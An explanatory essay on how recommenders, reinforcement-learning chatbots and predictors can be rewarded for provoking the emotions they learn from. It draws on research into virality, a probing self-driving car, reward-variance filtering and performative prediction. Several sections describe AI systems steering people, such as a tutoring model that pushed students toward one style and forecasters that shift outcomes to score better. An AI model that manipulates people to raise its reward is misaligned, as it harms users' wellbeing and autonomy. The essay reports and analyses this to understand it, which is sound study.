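# When learning systems gain from provoking the emotions they then learn from

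## How provoking emotion can pay for a learning system

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions, which the systems' own behaviour helps shape. Social media feeds are a familiar example. A feed shows a reader a post about a politician she dislikes, and she writes an angry reply. The service's ranking model, which scores posts to decide their order, trains on that reply. It then predicts a slightly higher chance of a reply when a similar post is shown to a similar reader. Because the service puts posts with a high predicted chance of a reply near the top, the reader's next feed contains more posts like the one that angered her. She then has more occasions to reply, which gives the model more replies to train on.

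For the loop to form, the service must count replies and its readers must reply more readily when they are angry. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants angry readers.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit or increase a training signal, such as clicks, replies, ratings or measured smiles. Clicks and replies are part of what companies call engagement, the recorded behaviour on a service, which also includes shares and time spent. A model trained only to predict replies gains nothing from anger as such, because correctly predicting silence scores as well as correctly predicting a furious answer. Pressure toward anger arises when a system acts on the predictions, as X (formerly Twitter) does when it ranks posts partly by predicted replies. The pressure can be more direct in reinforcement learning, where the system acts, receives a number called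 the reward, and is trained to make highly rewarded actions more likely. If the reward counts replies, training directly favours actions that produce them.

In *The Psychology of Virality*, a review of research on why some information spreads, Rathje and Van Bavel place emotions on two scales, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense it is. Anger is unpleasant and excitement is pleasant, but both are high in arousal. Sadness and calm are both low in arousal.

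### Three ways arousal can pay

The simplest case is a system whose training signal is the emotional reaction itself. Facebook lets users answer a post with one of six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry), which roughly correspond to emotions. As Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden note in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), the company announced that its ranking would give more weight to "deeper" engagement such as reactions and comments. Under such a rule, a post that leaves people unmoved scores badly even if they valued reading it.

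Provoking emotion can also give a learning system more data, because people who feel strongly may react more often. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of readers react to a calm post and 10% to a provocative one. If a service shows each post 1,000 times, it gets 20 reactions to the calm post and 100 to the provocative one. This fivefold gain assumes that only reactions count as data. A service that logs every showing, and counts the lack of a reaction as data too, gets 1,000 training examples from either post.

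A strong reaction may also reveal more about the person than a weak one. A furious reply to a post about rent control shows that the reader cares about the subject, and usually which side they are on, whereas a reader who scrolls past could hold almost any opinion. A system learns less from reactions it could already predict, so a picture that shocks everybody reveals little about any one viewer.

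A system can get one of these benefits without the others. A post that enrages every reader equally may collect thousands of rewarded replies but give the model no information about how readers differ. Asking readers whether they want to see fewer posts of this kind may be very informative without provoking any emotion. An assistant that trains on thumbs-up ratings would lose reward by making its users angry, even if angry users left more ratings, because most of the ratings would be bad. A rewarded reply also benefits the system immediately, whereas extra data and extra information help only once the model's predictions improve.

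### Incentives without aims

A system can provoke people without aiming to. Training adjusts parameters toward whatever scored well, so if posts that anger readers score well, the model learns to rank such posts highly, even if it has no concept of anger. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, treat search engines, recommenders and generative AI as one class of systems that elicit emotion by serving content. They argue that emotional harm can emerge from optimisation or from deployment at scale, including in systems that nobody designed to engage with emotion.

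*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides three terms that help specify when this will happen. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

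Suppose a feed's model would predict better next month if it collected many heated replies today. This creates an incentive to provoke, but myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate result, would normally hide it because today's choice of post gets no credit for next month's accuracy. An outer loop, which selects or tunes learners by their results on top of each learner's own training, can supply that credit. Krueger and colleagues found in simulations that adding an outer loop could reveal incentives that ordinary training had hidden. Even then, the learner may not pursue the incentive, perhaps because provocation is too hard to learn or because another incentive outweighs it. When the reply itself is the reward, myopic training doesn't hide the incentive, because the reply arrives immediately.

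An angry feed is therefore weak evidence that training taught the system to provoke anger. Users may have posted angry things that week, and a chronological feed would also have shown them. To show that a system responds to an incentive to provoke, researchers have to compare it with a version that lacks the incentive, or observe the behaviour increase during training.

Krueger and colleagues also call the wider phenomenon "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in a learner's incoming data caused by its own behaviour. They stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts, which changes its data in the way its designers hoped.

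### What people share and what they click

All of this assumes that people react more when something arouses them. The best-known evidence comes from newspaper readers. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) collected the 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008 and recorded which of them reached the paper's list of most e-mailed articles. About a fifth did. Human raters scored a random 2,566 articles for the emotions they evoked. Berger and Milkman controlled for, among other things, how prominently the home page had featured each article and how useful, interesting and surprising it was.

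An article one standard deviation above average in anger (roughly, angrier than five articles in six) had a 34% higher chance of making the list. The same step up in awe raised the chance by 30% and in anxiety by 21%, while sadness lowered it by 16%. The effect of anger matched that of 2.9 more hours as the site's lead story. Arousal fits this pattern better than unpleasantness, which cannot explain why positive articles did better than negative ones overall, or why anger and sadness had opposite effects despite being equally unpleasant. Berger and Milkman reason that arousal prepares people for actions such as sharing.

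Three small experiments tested the idea. Each gave participants one of two versions of a story and asked how likely they would be to share it, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one, 45 people read about an airline whose baggage handlers damaged a band's guitars. The average answer was 5.71 when the airline refused to pay and 3.37 when it offered to help with the cost. A funnier account of a sausage advertisement also scored higher than a duller one (3.97 against 2.92, with 49 people), but a sadder account of a woman's hand injury scored lower than a milder one (2.39 against 3.80, with 47 people). In each experiment, participants' ratings of their own energy and activation rose or fell along with their willingness to share. The field data deserve more weight, because these experiments measured only stated intentions, from fewer than 50 people at a time.

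A stronger claim, that bodily arousal from any source makes people share, has failed to replicate. Berger reported the effect in 2011 from an experiment with 40 undergraduates. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* describes two replications, with 111 and 160 participants, that raised arousal in the same way but asked about sharing on social media. Neither found an effect. The article did not cause the arousal in these experiments, so they leave open whether anger *at* an article leads people to share it. In marketing research, Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri (2026) find that changes in how emotional an influencer's content is raise the audience's arousal, which in turn raises engagement. Arousal caused by content is the relevant kind for a feed, which can arouse people only through the content it chooses.

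The figures for political posts are larger, but their causes are less certain. Rathje and colleagues analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. Each word referring to the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of a share or retweet, compared with 14% for each negative emotional word. Words about opponents were also associated with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions and many more "haha" reactions, which suggests mockery as well as rage. But these are correlations from one polarised country, and the data cannot separate readers' preferences from the effects of the platforms' ranking, which may have shown divisive posts to more people.

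Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, make a general version of this complaint, arguing that correlations and standard significance tests are ill suited to such noisy data. They were criticising a finding by Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, that messages spread further when they contain moral-emotional words, which express both a feeling and a moral judgement. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, later replicated the finding in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages, then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories. In the pooled data, each additional moral-emotional word went with about 12% more sharing (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), compared with 20% in the original study.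 The replication is evidence that the pattern was not a fluke, but it does not show that moral-emotional words cause the extra sharing.

The pattern also does not hold everywhere. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when a controversy centred on individual blame, but that the effect weakened and sometimes reversed on questions of governance. In health and crisis communication, a meta-analysis by Chen, Yan and Leach (2022), *Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?*, found larger effects for studies of positive emotion. Rathje and Van Bavel conclude that, in most studies, unpleasant, high-arousal content is the kind that spreads. Most of the exceptions they list, such as advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology, come from outside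 politics.

The evidence on clicks is causal because it comes from randomised experiments. Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. That gain is small for one headline but worthwhile for a site that shows headlines hundreds of millions of times.

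Arousal no longer predicted clicks when the researchers looked at particular emotions. Sad words raised clicks, fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. The table shows these results beside those of the newspaper study. Only the direction of the effects is comparable, because people rated whole articles in the newspaper study, while these results come from counting words in headlines.

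| One standard deviation more of | Chance of reaching the most e-mailed list (Berger and Milkman) | Odds of a click (Robertson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | no clear effect |
| Anxiety or fear | +21% (anxiety) | −0.7% (fear) |
| Sadness | −16% | +0.7% |
| Awe or joy | +30% (awe) | −0.9% (joy) |

Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because clicks are private, whereas shares are public and people use them to signal loyalties and protect their reputations. Anger may also matter more for replies than for reading. In the University of Virginia's *What makes ‘rage bait’ so hard to ignore?*, the psychologist Bethany Teachman explains that anger moves people to approach whatever caused it, whereas anxiety and sadness make them want to withdraw. If that is right, which emotion is most useful to provoke depends on the training signal, a distinction missing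 from claims that "algorithms reward outrage". A system that trains on clicks would gain from favouring gloomy headlines, while one that trains on shares or replies would gain from favouring infuriating ones.

### Whose reactions the system collects

Frequent reactions are not necessarily representative. Online reviews show this problem even without a feed. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings cluster at the extremes on most platforms. An important cause, which they confirmed with experiments and surveys, is that customers with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews. The clustering makes reviews less informative about what customers in general think. *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* describes an additional, slower process in which people with moderate experiences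 stop writing reviews sooner than people with extreme ones.

Who responds can change for trivial reasons. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl et al., 2025) found that users prone to writing negative reviews make up a larger share of reviewers at weekends, so a company that sends its requests on a Saturday collects worse ratings. But *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that reviews become less extreme and more representative when businesses invite customers to write them.

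This may reduce the advantage of 100 reactions over 20 for a learning system. The 100 may come from an unusual group of readers, and a model that trains on them may learn a lot about that group and very little about the other 900. The skew can be severe on social media. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. They also describe a survey of 511 Americans who expected divisive and negative posts to go viral but said that such posts should not. People's stated preferences (what they say they want when asked) can thus differ sharply from what the engagement record suggests.

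### Provocation that people want

Some activities are meant to stir up emotion. A comedian who tries out material every night and keeps the jokes that got laughs is learning in much the same way as the feed, and so is a game designer who adjusts a level until players shout at the screen. Therapists sometimes lead a client toward grief or anger on purpose. Even on social media, arousing content need not be hostile. *Why Do Some Social Media Posts Go Viral While Others Don't?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a study in which 289 people rated humorous memes. Amusement raised engagement, and political content tended to reduce sharing. A system trained on those reactions would be rewarded for serving more jokes and less politics.

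Ifländer and colleagues object to effects that harm a person's wellbeing, undermine their emotional autonomy or weaken their ability to regulate their feelings. They warn that even pleasant emotions can be a problem, because a steady supply of easy delight can draw people away from things they care about. Consent matters too. People who buy a ticket to the comedy club know what will happen there, but the reader who opened her feed to see what her friends were doing had not asked for the politician.

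## When strong reactions carry more information

A system may also provoke people to find out what they are like. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) rewarded a self-driving car in a simulator for becoming less uncertain about a nearby human driver, and the car began nudging into the driver's lane to test the response.

The car inferred whether the driver was attentive or distracted, and the same method could infer a driving style, such as aggressive or timid. The car did not infer emotion, and nobody measured whether the drivers got angry.

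### A car that tests other drivers

To learn from a response, the car needs to predict how each kind of driver would behave. Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers tend to choose actions that score highly on their own reward function, which combines terms for speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. Lower-scoring actions are exponentially less likely, but still possible. The researchers estimated the weights of these terms from demonstrations in the simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. If the car edges into the lane, an attentive driver should slow down or speed up to avoid it, while a distracted driver may carry on at the same speed.

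The car holds a belief, meaning a probability for each kind of driver, and updates it whenever the driver acts:

new belief in a kind of driver ∝ old belief × probability that this kind of driver would act this way

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the car rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the two kinds of driver are equally likely at first, and an attentive driver is four times as likely to brake as the other kind. If the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 80%.

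Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a belief is. With two possibilities, it is one bit when they are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. At each step the car's reward is:

H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × (reward for driving well)

The first two terms reward the car for reducing its uncertainty. The last term covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and the researchers chose its weight, λ, by experiment. The car repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, predicts how each kind of driver would respond, and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward.

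Without being scripted to do so, the car nudged into a neighbouring driver's lane, braked in front of a driver behind it, and inched into an intersection. A comparison car without the information terms in its objective kept to its lane, drove straight on and waited at the intersection. This is good evidence that the incentive to gather information caused the probing. However, the probing did not come from training, because the researchers wrote the incentive into the objective and the car pursued it by planning.

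Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, watching the road in some runs and playing a phone game in others. Averaged across both versions of the car, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both groups because its manoeuvres made the groups behave differently. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance when it cut in or braked, whereas the two groups drove much more alike around the passive car. The probing car also backed off from distracted drivers, for example by returning to its own lane.

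The study was small and did not establish how people feel about being probed, though Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may dislike it. They also assume that a driver's style stays fixed, but probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, and the car would then be learning about a driver whose style it had just changed. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to merging traffic, where a car probes other drivers to tell whether they are aggressive, neutral or cooperative.

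### How much a reaction reveals

A planner has to estimate how much a probe will teach it before seeing the response. The usual measure is expected information gain, which Lindley proposed in 1956 as a way to choose between experiments, according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024). It is the entropy of the belief beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives an equivalent form, which is easier to use when the outcome is simply whether a person reacts:

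expected information gain = H(reaction) − average of H(reaction, given the kind of person)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a person will react when their kind is unknown. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if their kind were known.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has two equally common kinds of user, A and B, and can send one of three messages.

| Message | Share of A who react | Share of B who react | Expected information gain |
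|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2% | 3% | about 0.0007 bits |
| Provocative | 10% | 60% | about 0.21 bits |
| Enraging to nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

The provocative message draws a reaction from 35% of users overall, which gives an entropy of 0.93 bits. The reaction rates of 10% for A and 60% for B have entropies of 0.47 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.72, so the message yields the difference of 0.21 bits. A user who reacts is 86% likely to be a B, and a user who stays silent is 69% likely to be an A. The calm message yields nearly 300 times less information because A and B respond to it almost identically, and the enraging message yields none because they respond exactly alike.

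How much a system learns from reactions therefore depends on how much they differ between people, not on how strong they are. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes the best question as one for which competing hypotheses confidently predict conflicting answers. By this rule, a polite question that got a yes from 10% of A and 60% of B would be as informative as the provocative message.

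Provocation can still help indirectly. If neither kind of user reacts to a message more than 3% of the time, the message can yield at most about 0.015 bits of information about which kind a user is. A system that gets only rare reactions may have to make them more common before it can tell people apart.

But milder stimuli sometimes separate people better than strong ones. *Moderate threat causes longer lasting disruption to processing in anxious individuals* measured how much threatening faces disrupted attention. The disruption varied with people's anxiety after ambiguous faces that blended surprise and fear, but not after plainly fearful ones. This pattern appeared only when the task came about three seconds after the face. Earlier studies with shorter gaps did find differences by anxiety after strong threats.

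Information also has to be about something useful. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that expected information gain can target almost any unknown quantity, so the designer's choice of target matters. Learning which readers get angry about rent control may do little to help a service predict which recipes they would enjoy.

Another weakness of the car's information reward is that it rewards certainty even when the belief is wrong. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for certainty with rewards for accuracy. They trained a language model to teach students simulated by another language model. Each student preferred one of two learning styles, and a separate classifier guessed which one from the conversation. In one version, the teacher received a bonus when the classifier assigned a higher probability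 to the correct style. In about 75% of comparisons, a language model judge preferred this teacher's personalisation to that of a teacher trained without the bonus.

In another version, the bonus depended only on how certain the classifier became. That teacher tended to steer students toward one style, and in one conversation it insisted on hands-on activities although the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the teacher trying to make the classifier more certain. They also blame the ordinary reward, because it ignored each student's preferences. A system with such an incentive can increase its reward by making people look more like a type it recognises.

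### Why identical rewards teach nothing

Reinforcement learning also depends on differences, but between the rewards for different responses. Policy-gradient methods are a form of it widely used to train language models. One of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

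If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the first two more likely. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters). A chatbot trained this way would learn nothing from a user who loved every response or one who was indifferent to them all.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a language model is likely to give to a prompt, however accurate the reward model is. A reward model is trained to predict human approval, and its scores are then used to train the language model. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement is proportional to the variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the mean) raised to the power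 −1/3. Other things being equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true human judgement. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the model much more slowly than reward models with variances from 0.31 to 0.63, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own response pairs correctly. Across all the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the training data.

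High variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains on its own score, but it was inaccurate, so these gains did not translate into higher true reward. If emotional reactions produce widely spread scores, they could speed up training in the same way, whether or not they reflect what people value.

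Developers often deal with low variance by discarding the prompts that produce it. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 answers to each mathematics question and drops any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. It keeps sampling until the batch is full. When the developers added this filter to their other improvements, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%.

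Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, go further by ranking prompts by reward variance and training only on the highest-ranked. This filter raised one model's average success rate across four puzzle, navigation and mathematics tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. When they trained a separate model on each quarter of the prompts, sorted by variance, performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

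Filtering changes which prompts the model trains on. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) explains that right-or-wrong rewards vary most on prompts that the model gets right half the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the DAPO filter for concentrating training on moderately difficult problems, and instead samples more answers to hard ones. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the choice of prompts changes the objective that training effectively optimises, even if the rewards stay the same.

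### Would filtering favour reactive users?

None of these filtering experiments used people's emotional reactions, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a chatbot earns 1 if a user reacts and 0 otherwise, and training samples a group of 16 responses to each user message. For a reserved user who reacts 2% of the time, about 72% of groups would be all zeros, and a filter like DAPO's would discard them. For a user who reacts 35% of the time, it would discard only about 0.1%. If each kind of user supplied half the groups at first, the more reactive kind would supply about 78% of those that remained. A simulated user or a reward model would have to supply the reactions, because a service can't realistically show one person 16 different responses to the same message.

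The same filter would discard many groups from a user who reacts to nearly everything. It would also keep groups from users who react at random, although their reactions don't show which response was better. Wang, Gui and colleagues found a similar limit in a game about crossing slippery ice. Filtering by variance clearly helped when up to half of the movement was random, but had no advantage when 80% to 100% was random.

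Graded ratings give a different result. Suppose a reserved user's ratings are evenly split between 3 and 4 out of 5, and a volatile user's between 1 and 5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so both users produce the same advantages, and a filter that removes only identical rewards would keep both. The *RAGEN-2* filter keeps the highest-variance prompts until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. The reserved user's variance is 0.25 and the volatile user's is 4, so with ten users of each kind and a share of 90%, the filter would drop all ten reserved users.

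Giving reactive users more weight could teach a system to provoke them if the reward counts any reaction. If the reward is approval, the system would instead learn to please volatile people, perhaps at the expense of reserved ones. A system can also treat users unevenly without filtering. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that some users' preferences are easier to satisfy, yet ordinary GRPO treats rewards from different users as interchangeable. The paper proposes comparing each reward with past rewards from users who share the same preference.

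The closest direct evidence comes from simulated users. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give emotional support, using the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward. They compared ordinary simulated users with users who were more demanding and more reserved about their feelings and needs. Models trained with the reserved users scored 66.4 instead of 79.2 when they reasoned before replying, and 19.8 instead of 61.7 when they did not. They did worse even when tested on reserved users. The researchers suggest that reserved users provide too little feedback for a model to discover what works. However, the comparison did not involve filtering, and it cannot show that expressiveness alone made the difference, because the reserved users also accepted fewer of the model's supportive strategies (33% against 52%).

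A training method can also create variance instead of selecting for it. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a second language model compare two responses to the same writing instruction. If it found no difference in quality, it added a requirement to the instruction. Training on the revised instructions led to an average score of 52.0 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for the original instructions. A system that learns from people's reactions could use the same approach, changing a message until it divided its audience, much as the car edged into a lane until drivers responded differently. Kim and colleagues only made tasks harder, so their results do not show whether such a system would provoke people.

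## A predictor retrained on reactions it caused

A model that predicts people's reactions can score better if those people become easier to predict. When a service acts on the model's predictions, it can change how people react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical framework for "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves wrong, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers fill it.

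Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that influential economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

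### Stability and optimality

Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that people would produce if the service deployed a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss (a measure of error) on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

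Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data.

Services usually cope with changing data by retraining. They collect recent data, fit a new model, deploy it and repeat. In the idealised version, each round picks the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model brought about. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, because no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model brings about. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

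Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. The coin carries a mark, X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the mark itself and ε is the influence of the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

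If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model gives a coin marked +1 a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the prediction less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this second effect is slightly larger.

### A worked example with anger

Suppose, for illustration, that a model predicts a probability t that a user will react angrily to a feed. The service shows more provocative posts to users with higher predictions, so the true probability of an angry reaction becomes:

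p = a + 0.5t

The constant a is the probability of anger when the model predicts none. It lies between 0 and 0.5, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the user reacts angrily and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (t − y)². On average it equals:

p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t² = p(1 − p) + (t − p)²

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the reaction is. It is largest when anger is as likely as not and zero when anger is certain or impossible. The other term measures how far the prediction is from the true probability.

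Retraining treats p as given, so it can reduce only the second term. It does so by predicting whatever share of users got angry in the previous round:

next t = a + 0.5 × current t

The prediction stops changing when t = a + 0.5t, which gives t = 2a. With a = 0.4 and a first prediction of 0, successive rounds give 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, approaching 0.8. At that point the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

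To find the optimum, substitute a + 0.5t for p in the loss:

PR(t) = (a + 0.5t)(1 − a − 0.5t) + (0.5t − a)² = a + (0.5 − 2a)t

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, so the lowest loss is at one end of the range. With a = 0.4, the loss is 0.4 − 0.3t, which falls to 0.10 at t = 1. The model then predicts anger with certainty, although only 90% of users get angry. This overstatement adds 0.01 to the loss, and the remaining unpredictability of users' reactions adds 0.09.

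With a = 0.2, the line is 0.2 + 0.1t and slopes the other way. Retraining settles at t = 0.4 with a loss of 0.24, but the lowest loss is 0.20, at t = 0, where only 20% of users get angry.

| Outcome | a = 0.4 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where retraining settles | t = 0.8, 80% angry, loss 0.16 | t = 0.4, 40% angry, loss 0.24 |
| Lowest loss | t = 1, 90% angry, loss 0.10 | t = 0, 20% angry, loss 0.20 |
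| Most angry reactions | t = 1, 90% angry, loss 0.10 | t = 1, 70% angry, loss 0.30 |

An accuracy objective therefore favours whichever state is easier to predict, which is fury in one case and indifference in the other. The favoured state changes at a = 0.25, where every prediction has the same loss. An objective that counts angry reactions favours t = 1 in both cases, because p always rises with t. With a = 0.2, this makes the predictions worse.

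Retraining also increases anger, although that isn't its objective. The share of users who get angry settles at 2a, twice what it would be if the model predicted no anger. The extra anger doesn't necessarily make people more predictable. Suppose a = 0.2 and the service showed everyone the feed it shows when t = 0, whatever the model predicted. An accurate model would then predict 20% and have a loss of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.24 that retraining reaches.

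Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a starker example in which opposite extremes are equally accurate. The true probability is one percentage point above any prediction up to 50%, and one point below any higher prediction. A predictor that stays near 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. Yet its loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Predicting 0 or 1 gives a loss of only 0.01. If the outcome were anger, the predictor would be equally accurate whether it angered almost everyone or almost no one.

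### Why retraining stops short

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of achieving a low performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, while *steering* means moving people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. The performative risk of a new model is the sum of two parts:

loss of the new model on current data + change in its loss when the data shift

When a = 0.4, the stable model predicts 0.8. On the current data, in which 80% of users get angry, its loss is 0.16, while a candidate that predicts 1 has a loss of 0.20, so retraining would reject the candidate. If the service deployed the candidate anyway, 90% of users would get angry and the candidate's loss would fall to 0.10. Retraining misses this because it uses only data collected before the candidate is deployed.

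The slope of the performative risk shows the same thing:

slope = 2(t − p) + 0.5(1 − 2t)

Retraining follows only the first part, which is zero at the stable point. The second part, which comes from steering, is −0.3 at t = 0.8 and +0.1 at t = 0.4, so in both cases moving the prediction further from 50% would lower the loss. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to steer is present but plain retraining hides it.

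The extreme optima in this example depend on the model's strong influence. If the true probability were 0.5 + 0.2t, retraining would settle at 0.625 and the optimum would be 0.667, but their losses would differ by only about 0.001. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the model's influence on the data. A system with little influence therefore has little to gain from steering.

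The gap also depends on what the model changes about people. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that retraining finds the optimum in a simple regression problem if deployment shifts only the average outcome, but falls short if deployment also changes the variance. The two are linked for a yes-or-no reaction, which has average p and variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes.

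When reactions come in degrees, the most accurate predictor may be one that keeps people calmer. Suppose people rate their anger on an open-ended scale, and a prediction of t makes the average rating and the standard deviation both equal 1 + 0.5t. Retraining settles at t = 2, with an average squared error of 4. The error is lowest at t = 0, where it is 2, because angrier audiences vary more and are harder to predict.

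### Optimisers that would steer

A system can find the optimum if it compares models by what happens after deployment, for example by deploying slightly different versions and moving toward those with lower loss. In the anger example with a = 0.4, a company might use A/B tests to give different users different versions. It would measure a loss of 0.16 for t = 0.8 and 0.13 for t = 0.9, and repeated tests would lead it to t = 1. The tests would act as an outer loop of the kind that can reveal hidden incentives.

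Small steps can lead to a poor solution if the performative risk has several low points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe searching more widely with bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The service can also learn how people respond to predictions and then look for the best model without deploying each candidate. To do this, it needs records of past predictions, preferably with some random variation, so that it can separate the effect of a prediction from the reasons for making it.

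Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that long-horizon optimisation, which credits an action with its later effects, gives recommenders a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

A forecaster who understands its own influence could also steer the outcomes it forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, both for human experts and for AI systems that only make forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, provided that forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do influence outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected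 score almost never matches the probabilities that result from it, under fairly mild assumptions. In their simulations, which include yes-or-no outcomes that depend linearly on the forecast, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

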